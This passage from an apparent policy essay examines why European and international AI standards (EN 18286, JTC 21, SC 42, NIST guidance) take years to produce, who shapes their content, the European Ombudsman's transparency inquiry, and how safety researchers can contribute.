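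The comparison also fits the European case poorly. A program that sorts job applications can discriminate without being able to work alone for 16 hours, and the tests for that discrimination need not change every four months. The horizon is much more relevant to general-purpose models and agents. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027, and CEN and CENELEC took the average time to draft and deliver them, the Commission would cite them around spring 2031.

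### What goes out of date first

Suppose a committee had decided in March 2023 to test for dangerous autonomy with software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. GPT-4 would have failed nearly all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, would have completed about half, according to METR's January 2026 table. On a 36-month schedule, the committee would have published the test in March 2026, the same month that METR tested a model with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Most new frontier models would have passed easily, so a regulator could no longer have used the score to tell which of them was more capable.

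ISO first reviews a Technical Specification about three years after publishing it, so a task list that was already three years old at publication would be about six years old at its first review.

A threshold can stay useful longer than the benchmark used to measure it. If the committee defined the danger as "lets a person without training break into a hospital's network", the definition would stay meaningful even after every model could do this. The committee would need new tasks to measure it, and perhaps new assumptions about the hospital's defences. It makes sense to keep the definition in the standard and let somebody update the tasks more often. ISO does something similar with currency codes, which a separate maintenance agency updates. MLCommons gets part of the same benefit by grading chatbots against reference models that it can replace.

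Reporting rules go out of date slowly. A standard might require a report to state how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had and how uncertain the result is. That requirement would have been as useful for GPT-4 as it is for an agent in 2026. Most management processes also go out of date slowly. The duties in ISO/IEC 42001 do not depend on how long a task a model can handle, and a company whose models change every few months may need them more than others.

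A management standard can remain in use because it requires little. An auditor who accepted 50 questions about hacking as a documented test in 2023 could accept the same 50 questions today, because the standard is still in force even though the questions are out of date. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask when a company last changed its tests, and committees could write that question into a management standard without naming a benchmark.

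Terms fall somewhere in between. Most of SC 42's 2022 vocabulary still works, because a new kind of system rarely makes an old definition of "AI system" false. But the vocabulary lacks the words people need for the new problems.

### Where the months go

For EN 18286, the public dates show how long each step took.

| Step | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| From request to enquiry draft | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 |
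| Enquiry, comments and last vote | October 2025 to June 2026 | 8 |
| From the vote to adoption | June to July 2026 | 1 |
| Commission's review and citation | July to October 2026 | 3 |

JTC 21 took 29 of the 41 months to prepare a draft for countries to vote on. Shorter voting periods would have saved a little time at the end, but the standard would still have missed both of the Commission's deadlines by a wide margin.

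ISO votes take up a similar share. For an International Standard, the usual voting and comment periods add up to 40 to 48 weeks, or about 9 to 11 months of a 36-month project. Halving these periods would save about five months. With D = 4, the horizon would then grow 215-fold during the project instead of 512-fold.

The time before the votes is harder to explain. Slides published by the Council of the European Union describe the AI standards as highly complex and the first of their kind, and mention that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard. The industry association Orgalim complains of a shortage of standards experts. Both accounts are consistent with JTC 21 having plenty of members but too few who could turn a long discussion into a clause. That would also explain why CEN and CENELEC gave the six most delayed drafts to people who were already active instead of recruiting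 more. Most of these people work on standards alongside another job, and nobody seems to have published how many hours they can spare.

Scientific readiness matters most for tests. If researchers do not know how often a red team misses an attack, a committee cannot find out by holding more meetings. Quality management probably came first in Europe partly because its science was ready. JTC 21 could also build on ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and on ISO/IEC 42001. But immature science cannot explain every delay. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 relies mostly on established techniques, and it took longer than any other document in the first table.

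In Europe, legal review comes on top. In CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity*, the two bodies divide the process for a harmonised standard as follows:

| Phase | Average in 2024 | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | Commission |
| Drafting | 3.1 years, or 4.4 if based on ISO or IEC work | CEN and CENELEC, with checks by the Commission's consultants |
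| Submission and citation | 1.2 years | 0.3 CEN and CENELEC, 0.9 Commission |

CEN and CENELEC point out that ordinary European standards, which need no legal review, take 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft. They conclude that harmonised standards take longer mainly because of the extra legal procedures. They have an interest in this conclusion, since it puts most of the blame on the Commission. Harmonised standards may also take longer to draft because they cover harder subjects or have to match a law closely. Those written from scratch in Europe take about half a year longer to draft than ordinary standards, while those based on ISO or IEC work take nearly two years longer, which suggests that fitting an international standard to a European law takes a lot of effort.

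The explanation works less well for AI. For the AI standards, the Commission replaced the outside consultants with its own staff. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and seven have registered as observers in JTC 21. When EN 18286 was finished, the last step took three months instead of the usual 1.2 years. Early review seems to have worked for that standard, but one management standard is weak evidence for what will happen with a cybersecurity standard.

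### Testing the remedies

JTC 21 missed its deadlines. The Commission cannot fine volunteers for finishing late, so a binding deadline will change little unless missing it has a consequence. The obvious one is for the Commission to adopt common specifications instead. CEN and CENELEC would then lose control of the text, so companies that prefer to write their own rules would have a reason to finish on time.

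This threat is only credible if the Commission can write the specifications. In the Omnibus, legislators listed common specifications as late, alongside the standards they were supposed to replace. The Commission, just as much as JTC 21, needs people who understand AI testing. *Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), adds that extending common specifications to more laws before the wider reform risks fragmentation and uncertainty, and that nobody has yet resolved who owns the copyright.

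Orgalim opposes adding new official standards bodies because the same few experts would have to cover more committees. This is a good objection to a second JTC 21, but a weaker one to borrowing a finished specification, since the people who wrote it have already done the work. A benchmark from MLCommons might save a committee much of those 29 months, though the committee would still have to check the benchmark and would have less influence on the result.

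Interim texts could help sooner. A provider could read the draft of EN 18286 a year before the Commission cited the final version. If authorities had accepted the draft as partial evidence of compliance, careful companies could have started in late 2025, at the risk of having to change their procedures after the enquiry. That risk is tolerable for a management standard, because a company can add a missing record fairly easily. It would be greater for a company that had trained its model to pass a draft test.

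Dropping the second vote saves a few months at most, and the countries lose their last chance to reject changes the committee made after the enquiry. EN 18286 had a formal vote anyway, so the shortcut apparently did not speed up the first standard.

The Commission's freedom to depart from international standards could save more time. Harmonised standards written from scratch took 16 months less to draft in 2024 than those based on ISO or IEC work. But if the Commission did depart from international standards, a developer would face one test in Europe and another elsewhere, and a method that NIST had spent years bringing through SC 42 might no longer count in the EU. For tests of frontier models, that seems a lot to give up to save 16 months.

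AI tools may speed up the writing itself. ISO and the IEC issued new guidance in June 2026 on how committees may use them, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026). ANSI also invited NIST, the Linux Foundation and others to discuss AI tools, faster reviews and fast-track procedures at its July summit. In an afternoon, a model can sort 800 comments by clause, find contradictions between two drafts and propose wording, and it could be most helpful to experts who are new to drafting. It cannot resolve a disagreement between, say, Germany and France over an acceptable error rate. Using a model to help write a test it will later have to pass is also somewhat awkward, so committees would be wise to limit it to clerical work in that case.

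Much of this would help management standards more than tests. For tests, it would probably save more time to keep quickly changing numbers out of documents that dozens of countries must vote on. A committee could agree on how to choose tasks, measure error and report results, and a laboratory such as NIST's could issue new tasks every few months. Someone would then have to oversee the laboratory, because its choice of tasks would strongly influence who passes.

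### The defence of slow consensus

Critics of the system can point to real losses from the 16-month delay. Someone who applies for a job in 2027 may face a high-risk AI system without the protections the EU had promised by then. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money early, while their slower competitors got more time for free.

Defenders answer that consensus improves the result. The slides for the Council describe it as crucial for high-quality standards but note that it takes time, and Orgalim wants faster work only if quality and consensus do not suffer. Their case is particularly strong in Europe, because harmonised standards have legal effects. In its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, the EU's Court of Justice stressed that the Commission has to monitor the drafting in detail and check the result. A text that can relieve a company of proving its compliance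 deserves more scrutiny than a NIST guideline, which a company can ignore. And if a small drafting group makes a mistake in a rush, thousands of providers may copy it.

This justifies the months spent raising and answering objections. It does much less to justify the average of 1.7 years before drafting starts, or the 0.9 years that a finished standard waits for the Commission, because the committee is not negotiating during either period. Together, these periods make up 2.6 of the 6.1 years. The Commission could not cut all of this time, since it consults governments and other interested parties while it prepares a request. But it could come quite close to its four-year target by speeding up its own work, without shortening the experts' debate.

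The defence is harder to judge for AI because JTC 21 lost most of its time in drafting and its working documents are not public. Outsiders cannot tell whether those 29 months went into settling serious disagreements or into teaching newcomers how to write a requirement. Serious disagreements would be a reason for patience, while inexperience would be a reason for better training and paid editors. CEN and CENELEC could help answer this by publishing how long the committee spent on each kind of problem in each draft.

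Slow consensus also does less harm when people have an alternative to use in the meantime. A US agency that needs a test this year can use a NIST guideline and explain why. The EU gave providers fewer alternatives, then delayed the law's duties when both the standards and the alternatives were late. It has left itself less room for another delay, and the duties for hiring and similar uses will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not JTC 21 has finished the standards on robustness and cybersecurity.

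## Who decides what enters a standard

JTC 21 keeps its working documents private, so outsiders cannot see who asked for a particular clause or who opposed it, but the published rules and correspondence show who has power at each step. American politicians set much of NIST's agenda. In the committees, influence depends heavily on who has time to attend and draft. In Europe, the Commission can reject the resulting standard.

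### Political control of NIST's agenda

NIST's staff write its guidelines, but Congress and the White House choose many of the subjects. Congress ordered the AI RMF in 2020, and a bill from October 2026 would assign NIST new voluntary standards. If the bill passes, NIST will have to work on them even if its scientists think the subjects are premature. SC 42, by contrast, can vote down a premature project. Under the current Circular A-119, a private body would still have to adopt NIST's texts before they counted as voluntary consensus standards.

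The White House can also tell NIST what to leave out. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. NIST was still revising the framework in June 2026 and does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the official text is still version 1.0, from January 2023.

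Some parts of that text are more likely to change than others. Under one of the six Govern categories, organisations should prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks, so NIST would have to rewrite that category. A Measure subcategory covers assessing the environmental impact of training and managing models, but it does not mention climate change, so NIST could keep it on a literal reading. It is less clear whether NIST would have to change the Generative AI Profile, which covers misinformation under one of its 12 risks, because the White House named only the AI RMF itself.

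An administration can reasonably argue that elected officials should decide which social aims a federal guideline promotes. The White House presented the change as a matter of free speech. But researchers can also measure misinformation by testing how often a model writes false news stories and how many readers believe them. A researcher with a good test could still take it to SC 42's project on generative AI risks, though it would be harder to get it into NIST guidance first.

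Political direction has also added safety work, such as NIST's guidance on AI incidents, which began with the same Action Plan. None of the subjects on the removal list concerns dangerous capabilities or loss of control, but researchers in those fields still have reason to worry about the precedent, because a later president could remove their subjects just as quickly.

### Executive Order 14434 and the word for AI

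In Executive Order 14434 of September 2026, the White House renamed the whole subject "super intelligence" without changing its legal scope, so the term may cover a program that filters spam. Safety researchers already use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far more capable than people in almost every field.

The order does not bind ISO, INCITS/AI or private companies, and SC 42's documents all build on the term "AI system" from ISO/IEC 22989. If NIST sends INCITS/AI a text with the new word, the committee will probably change it back to "AI system" in the first round. Because the scope is the same, the change should take an editor an afternoon.

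The order causes more trouble when a writer needs the older meaning. A NIST author writing about systems that outperform their human supervisors at everything would have to invent a term, because the obvious one now also covers spam filters. Readers who compare NIST's October incident practices with ISO/IEC 25870 also have to know that "SI" and "AI" mean the same thing. NIST had listed terminology among the topics most ready for a standard, but the US government and the committees now use different terms for the most basic concept.

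### Who proposes, edits and objects

Once a text leaves NIST, the White House has no direct control over it. A national body proposes a project to SC 42, and other countries have to support it. In Europe, the Commission has far more control over which subjects the standards cover, because it writes the request that CEN and CENELEC accept. Its request for the AI Act covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which deal with high-risk systems. A researcher with a method for something else has to wait for another request or find another project.

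The editor and the working group's convener have the most influence during drafting. Large technology companies do not hold all of these posts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, convenes the JTC 21 group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group produced EN 18286, the only AI Act standard with legal effect so far.

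Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings without a vote. They explain what the law requires and warn the experts about problems that could later prevent citation. In February 2025 they reviewed all the drafts against a checklist, under which the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product instead of the company's competence or resources. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

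An expert can ignore such a warning, but the Commission decides whether the standard gets legal effect. It used this power when it judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's article on quality management. According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), risk in ISO's text means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a hiring program wrongly rejects disabled applicants, a company using ISO's definition might record the risk of a lawsuit, but under the Act the harm to the applicants counts even if nobody sues. JTC 21 therefore could not simply adopt the ISO text, although countries had already voted for it.

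How much an objection counts depends on who makes it. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leaders have to judge which parts are important. They can hardly claim consensus if the whole German delegation objects to an error rate, but if the only objection comes from one academic, they can consider her argument, reject it and continue. She therefore has a much better chance if she persuades her national body, which can raise the same objection and back it with its vote.

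Even after a standard is cited in the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that it does not satisfy the law it supports. The Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A researcher cannot start this procedure herself, but she can give a government the evidence.

### Who sits in JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, counted JTC 21's members for a report in January 2025. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a membership list, so the group had to identify the members itself. The Commission and JTC 21 have since given their own figures.

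| Source | People covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 participants it identified | More than half from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia, 9% from civil society |
| Commission, January 2025 | More than 200 registered experts | Industry in the majority; no official breakdown |
| JTC 21 questionnaire, launched March 2025 | Experts in the working groups | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |

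In its January answer, the European Commission did not dispute that industry had the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that many more civil society experts took part than in other product safety work, and named children's rights groups, consumer groups and equality bodies.

The campaign group had missed more than a quarter of the registered experts. If 200 people had registered and 72 of the 143 it found worked for companies or consultancies, the share among those found would be just over half. The share in the whole committee could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 57 did, to nearly 65%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing people may differ from the ones the group found. For example, if consultants advertise their committee work online more often than civil servants do, the group's count would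 overstate the share of consultants.

The questionnaire and the count could both be right, although they seem to conflict. The campaign group could have classed a self-employed consultant as a consultant, and JTC 21 could have classed the same person as "independent". If the corporate majority was narrow, reclassifying a few such people would reverse it. Experts from civil society may also have been more willing than others to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness. The results are on a platform that only members can open, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how the task group sorted them.

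Nobody seems to have published a comparable breakdown for SC 42 or INCITS/AI. SC 42 has over 250 experts, but there is apparently no public count of how many work for AI developers. For the American route, the lack of a breakdown for INCITS/AI is the more serious gap, because INCITS/AI decides which proposals to send to SC 42 and how the United States votes on them.

Even a perfect count of a committee's members would need a rule for judging whether they are balanced. ANSI's usual criterion for American National Standards is that no interest category should have a majority of the members, or more than a third if the standard concerns safety. JTC 21 does not have to follow this rule, but by the campaign group's figures, companies and consultancies together would exceed both limits. However, ANSI's rule separates producers from users. A bank that buys AI systems wants different things from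 the company that sells them, so a table that puts both under "companies" cannot show whether one side dominates.

### From seats to influence

Members do not have equal influence, and a small group can easily be absent from an important meeting. About 13 of the 143 people in the campaign group's count came from civil society. If a random 15 of the 143 attended a drafting session, there would be a 22% chance that none came from civil society. Actual attendance is not random. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while the environmental coalition ECOS seems mostly to follow the work from outside.

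A multinational company can also seek seats through its offices in several countries. According to the European Commission, the committee's online platform lists each expert's national body but not their employer. Ten employees of one company could therefore appear as experts from ten countries, although their e-mail addresses would often reveal their employer to other members.

Critics sometimes point to more visible signs of influence, such as JTC 21's February 2024 plenary, which was held in Microsoft's Dublin office and co-hosted by the Irish standards body NSAI. The European Commission replied that national bodies take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. Providing a venue may earn a company some goodwill, but it is weak evidence that Microsoft changed any clause of a standard.

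Better evidence comes from outside AI. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about product standards. They concluded that companies had more influence in ISO and the IEC when they learned of proposals early and their national system could present a common position. This favoured Europeans over Americans, despite the size of the US market. The finding suggests that counting participants misses much of what determines influence, though it relies on companies' own accounts of their success.

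No published study seems to trace a clause in an AI standard to the participant who wanted it. Such a study would need the successive drafts, the comments on each draft, the commenters' employers, and the committee's reasons for accepting or rejecting each comment. Anyone can attempt this for the Model Context Protocol, because its maintainers discuss changes in public. For JTC 21 and SC 42, only insiders have the documents, and confidentiality rules limit what they can publish.

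#### Capture and expertise

A company can change a standard's text because it has relevant knowledge or because it has an interest in the outcome, and usually it has both. The change can fairly be attributed to expertise if a developer shows, with data that others can examine, that a proposed test gives wrong results, and the committee then changes the test. Capture means that participants get a text that serves them at the expense of the standard's purpose, and that the committee would probably have rejected after a fair hearing of the evidence.

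ISO/IEC 42119-8, the project on assessing text-generating AI, shows how hard it is to tell self-interest from honest expert judgment. It will not set a minimum number of red-teaming prompts. A developer might have wanted this omission to save money or to make a favourable report easier to produce, but an honest expert could also have argued for it. The published scope is compatible with both explanations.

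The comment record could help show whether capture or expertise better explains a committee's decision. Suppose someone proposed a minimum sample size, with data showing that small samples miss serious failures, and the committee dropped it after a developer complained about cost. Capture would be the more plausible explanation, unless independent evaluators also opposed the minimum, in which case expertise would be more plausible. The outcome is also evidence, since a committee full of developers that requires detailed reports of failed safeguards has apparently resisted its members' commercial interests, at least on that point.

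The strongest reply to the capture argument is that companies have knowledge nobody else has, such as how millions of people use their models and which filters they run. The European Commission adds that companies are the main users of harmonised standards. Both points justify giving companies seats, but not a majority. Neither point justifies keeping their names secret, because an expert's argument is no weaker when readers know who pays her.

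Who is missing from a committee can also affect what enters a standard. A committee may never discuss deceptive behaviour by models because no member has studied it, even if no company tried to keep the subject out. Fixing this would require adding someone who knows the research, not publishing more information about the existing members.

### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

Before it complained, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that Small Business Standards convenes. The Commission answered in August that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the agendas and minutes directly.

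By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complaint was dated 16 July 2025, and Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025). The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. It also wanted consultants to declare their interests and name the clients they represented.

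The inquiry concerned the Commission because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, pointed out in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the standards would involve broader choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org*, that harmonised standards "form part of EU law". She found this hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. She asked 13 questions and demanded documents for inspection, including a list of the members' names and employers.

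#### What the Commission answered

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it has to monitor the work in detail and check the finished standards, but said it cannot interfere in their technical content as long as the experts follow EU law. It had no official statistics on how many members came from industry or civil society.

The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have ensured appropriate representation, but it does not have the figures to judge their answers. It could correct this by requiring each report to include a breakdown by employer, without publishing anyone's name.

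The European Commission cited the committees' own secrecy rules. Working documents must stay within the participating bodies, and the code of conduct bars experts from revealing who said something, or that person's affiliation, without consent. The Commission argued that the 2024 ruling does not open drafts and minutes to the public, because a draft becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. It added that disclosing preparatory texts would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

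The legal distinction is coherent, but it gives the public access after the important choices have been made. Anyone may comment on a CEN or CENELEC enquiry draft through a national body, but commenters see only the draft. Someone could spend a week arguing for a stricter error rate without knowing that the committee rejected the same idea a year earlier, or why.

The Commission also rejected the rules it applies to its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would stop AI providers from helping to write the standards that apply to them, and the committee would lose much of its technical knowledge. This is a good reason not to exclude providers, but the committee could let them stay and still publish its experts' employers. The Commission's concern about CEN and CENELEC's business model is more serious, because the two bodies' members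 sell standards, but a company that needs a standard could hardly use a list of experts instead.

#### From the April letter to the outcome

In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include more groups, but she was not satisfied on transparency. The Court had not decided whether the public interest in reading a finished standard extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

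On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to improve transparency around the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot force the Commission to comply, and she has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. But her request puts pressure on the Commission, which now has to defend the secrecy of texts that can become EU law.

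The Commission had already moved some way in this direction with its October 2026 proposal. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the proposal would introduce new transparency and accountability requirements and oblige standards bodies to ensure that small companies, civil society, academia and public authorities can take part. Standards bodies could easily meet a duty to invite academics, but outsiders could study influence properly if the bodies also had to publish the academics' objections and the replies.

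The proposal would also benefit readers by putting standards developed under EU law in free repositories. The Commission should disclose EN 18286 without waiting for that. The standard has appeared in the Official Journal, as Arthur Cox reported, so by the Commission's own reasoning it is now part of EU law and must be disclosed.

### Competition between states

Governments care about standards because a company gains when an international standard matches what it already does. In the AI Action Plan, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it told the State and Commerce Departments to counter authoritarian influence in international bodies.

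China has ordinary reasons to take part too. Its national standards strategy of October 2021 aimed to adopt at least 85% of international standards by 2025, and a country that plans to adopt most international standards will want to help write them. China also has a large AI industry, so SC 42 probably includes many Chinese experts.

China's formal power there is limited to one vote and the post of convener in the group on computational approaches. The United States also has one vote and convenes the group on data. A convener from either country could favour a method that suits that country's companies, so the sensible check is whether laboratories elsewhere can repeat the results.

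The EU's strongest source of influence over standards is its market. The Commission did not need a majority in SC 42 to reject ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, and any company that wants the presumption of conformity has to accept that decision. In January 2025 the Commission said that some other international standards might still suit European interests, partly because European experts had been heavily involved in writing them, but that it would assess them before giving them legal effect. In October 2026 it proposed closer coordination of the EU's work in international bodies and an Expert Centre on European Standardisation for "strategic steering", The Brussels Times reported. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color described the aim as keeping China from dominating the design of technical standards.

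Rivalry between countries probably makes it less difficult to agree on terms and reporting rules than on tests of dangerous capabilities. American and Chinese experts can agree that a report should state how many attacks the testers tried, but they are unlikely to exchange attacks that reveal how to break into a power grid. An international standard on such tests may have to specify only the method and let each government keep its own tasks.

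### What a safety researcher can do

A university researcher who wants to influence a standard has several options, and those that take less time give her less control. The times in this table are rough estimates for one person.

| Option | Time | Money | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a NIST draft | 1 to 3 days | None | NIST decides what to use |
| Comment on an enquiry draft through a national body | 2 to 5 days | Usually none | The method is largely settled |
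| Advise a group that already has a seat | 5 to 10 days a year | Usually none | Somebody else argues the case |
| Join a national committee and a working group | 13 days a year or more | Membership fees in some countries, travel | She needs a nomination |

The last estimate assumes a two-hour call every other week and two hours of preparation for each. That adds up to 104 hours a year, or 39 working days over a 36-month project, not counting travel to a plenary or time spent reading several hundred comments. An employee of an AI company may do this as part of her job, but an academic has to fit it around teaching and papers. She also gets little credit from a university that counts publications, because the finished standard names the committee instead of the individual authors.

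Fees are a smaller obstacle than time for a well-funded university, but they can exclude a small non-profit. INCITS charges its members, while other national bodies set their own terms. People outside the committees also have to buy the finished texts. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for its overview of AI testing, so ten documents at that price would cost 1,590 francs.

European researchers and other experts can get support for standards work from the EU-funded StandICT.eu programme, and the Commission has given grants to recruit people from universities, small companies and civil society. The Commission also funds the four organisations that EU law recognises as speaking for under-represented interests. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000, while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their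 standards work, not only AI. The organisations still report difficulties because projects take years and few people have the necessary skills.

Before joining, the researcher should publish any method she plans to contribute. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, contributors assign the exploitation rights to the two bodies but may keep using their own material as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. Publishing first avoids later arguments about these rights and gives other experts something they can read and cite without breaking confidentiality.

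A researcher who studies AI governance must also weigh confidentiality when deciding whether to join the committee, because membership would give her access to the best evidence about influence but stop her from publishing much of it.

Her most useful contribution is a replacement clause backed by data. If she wants the red-teaming text, 42119-7, to require testers to report their effort, she could use existing results to show how much the success rate changes with the number of attempts, the hours spent and the access to the model. She could send the same text to INCITS/AI, to a colleague in the British or Japanese committee, and to MLCommons, which has a liaison with SC 42. If two or three national bodies then submit similar comments, the working group has to answer them as national positions, while it could easily dismiss a single e-mail from a university.
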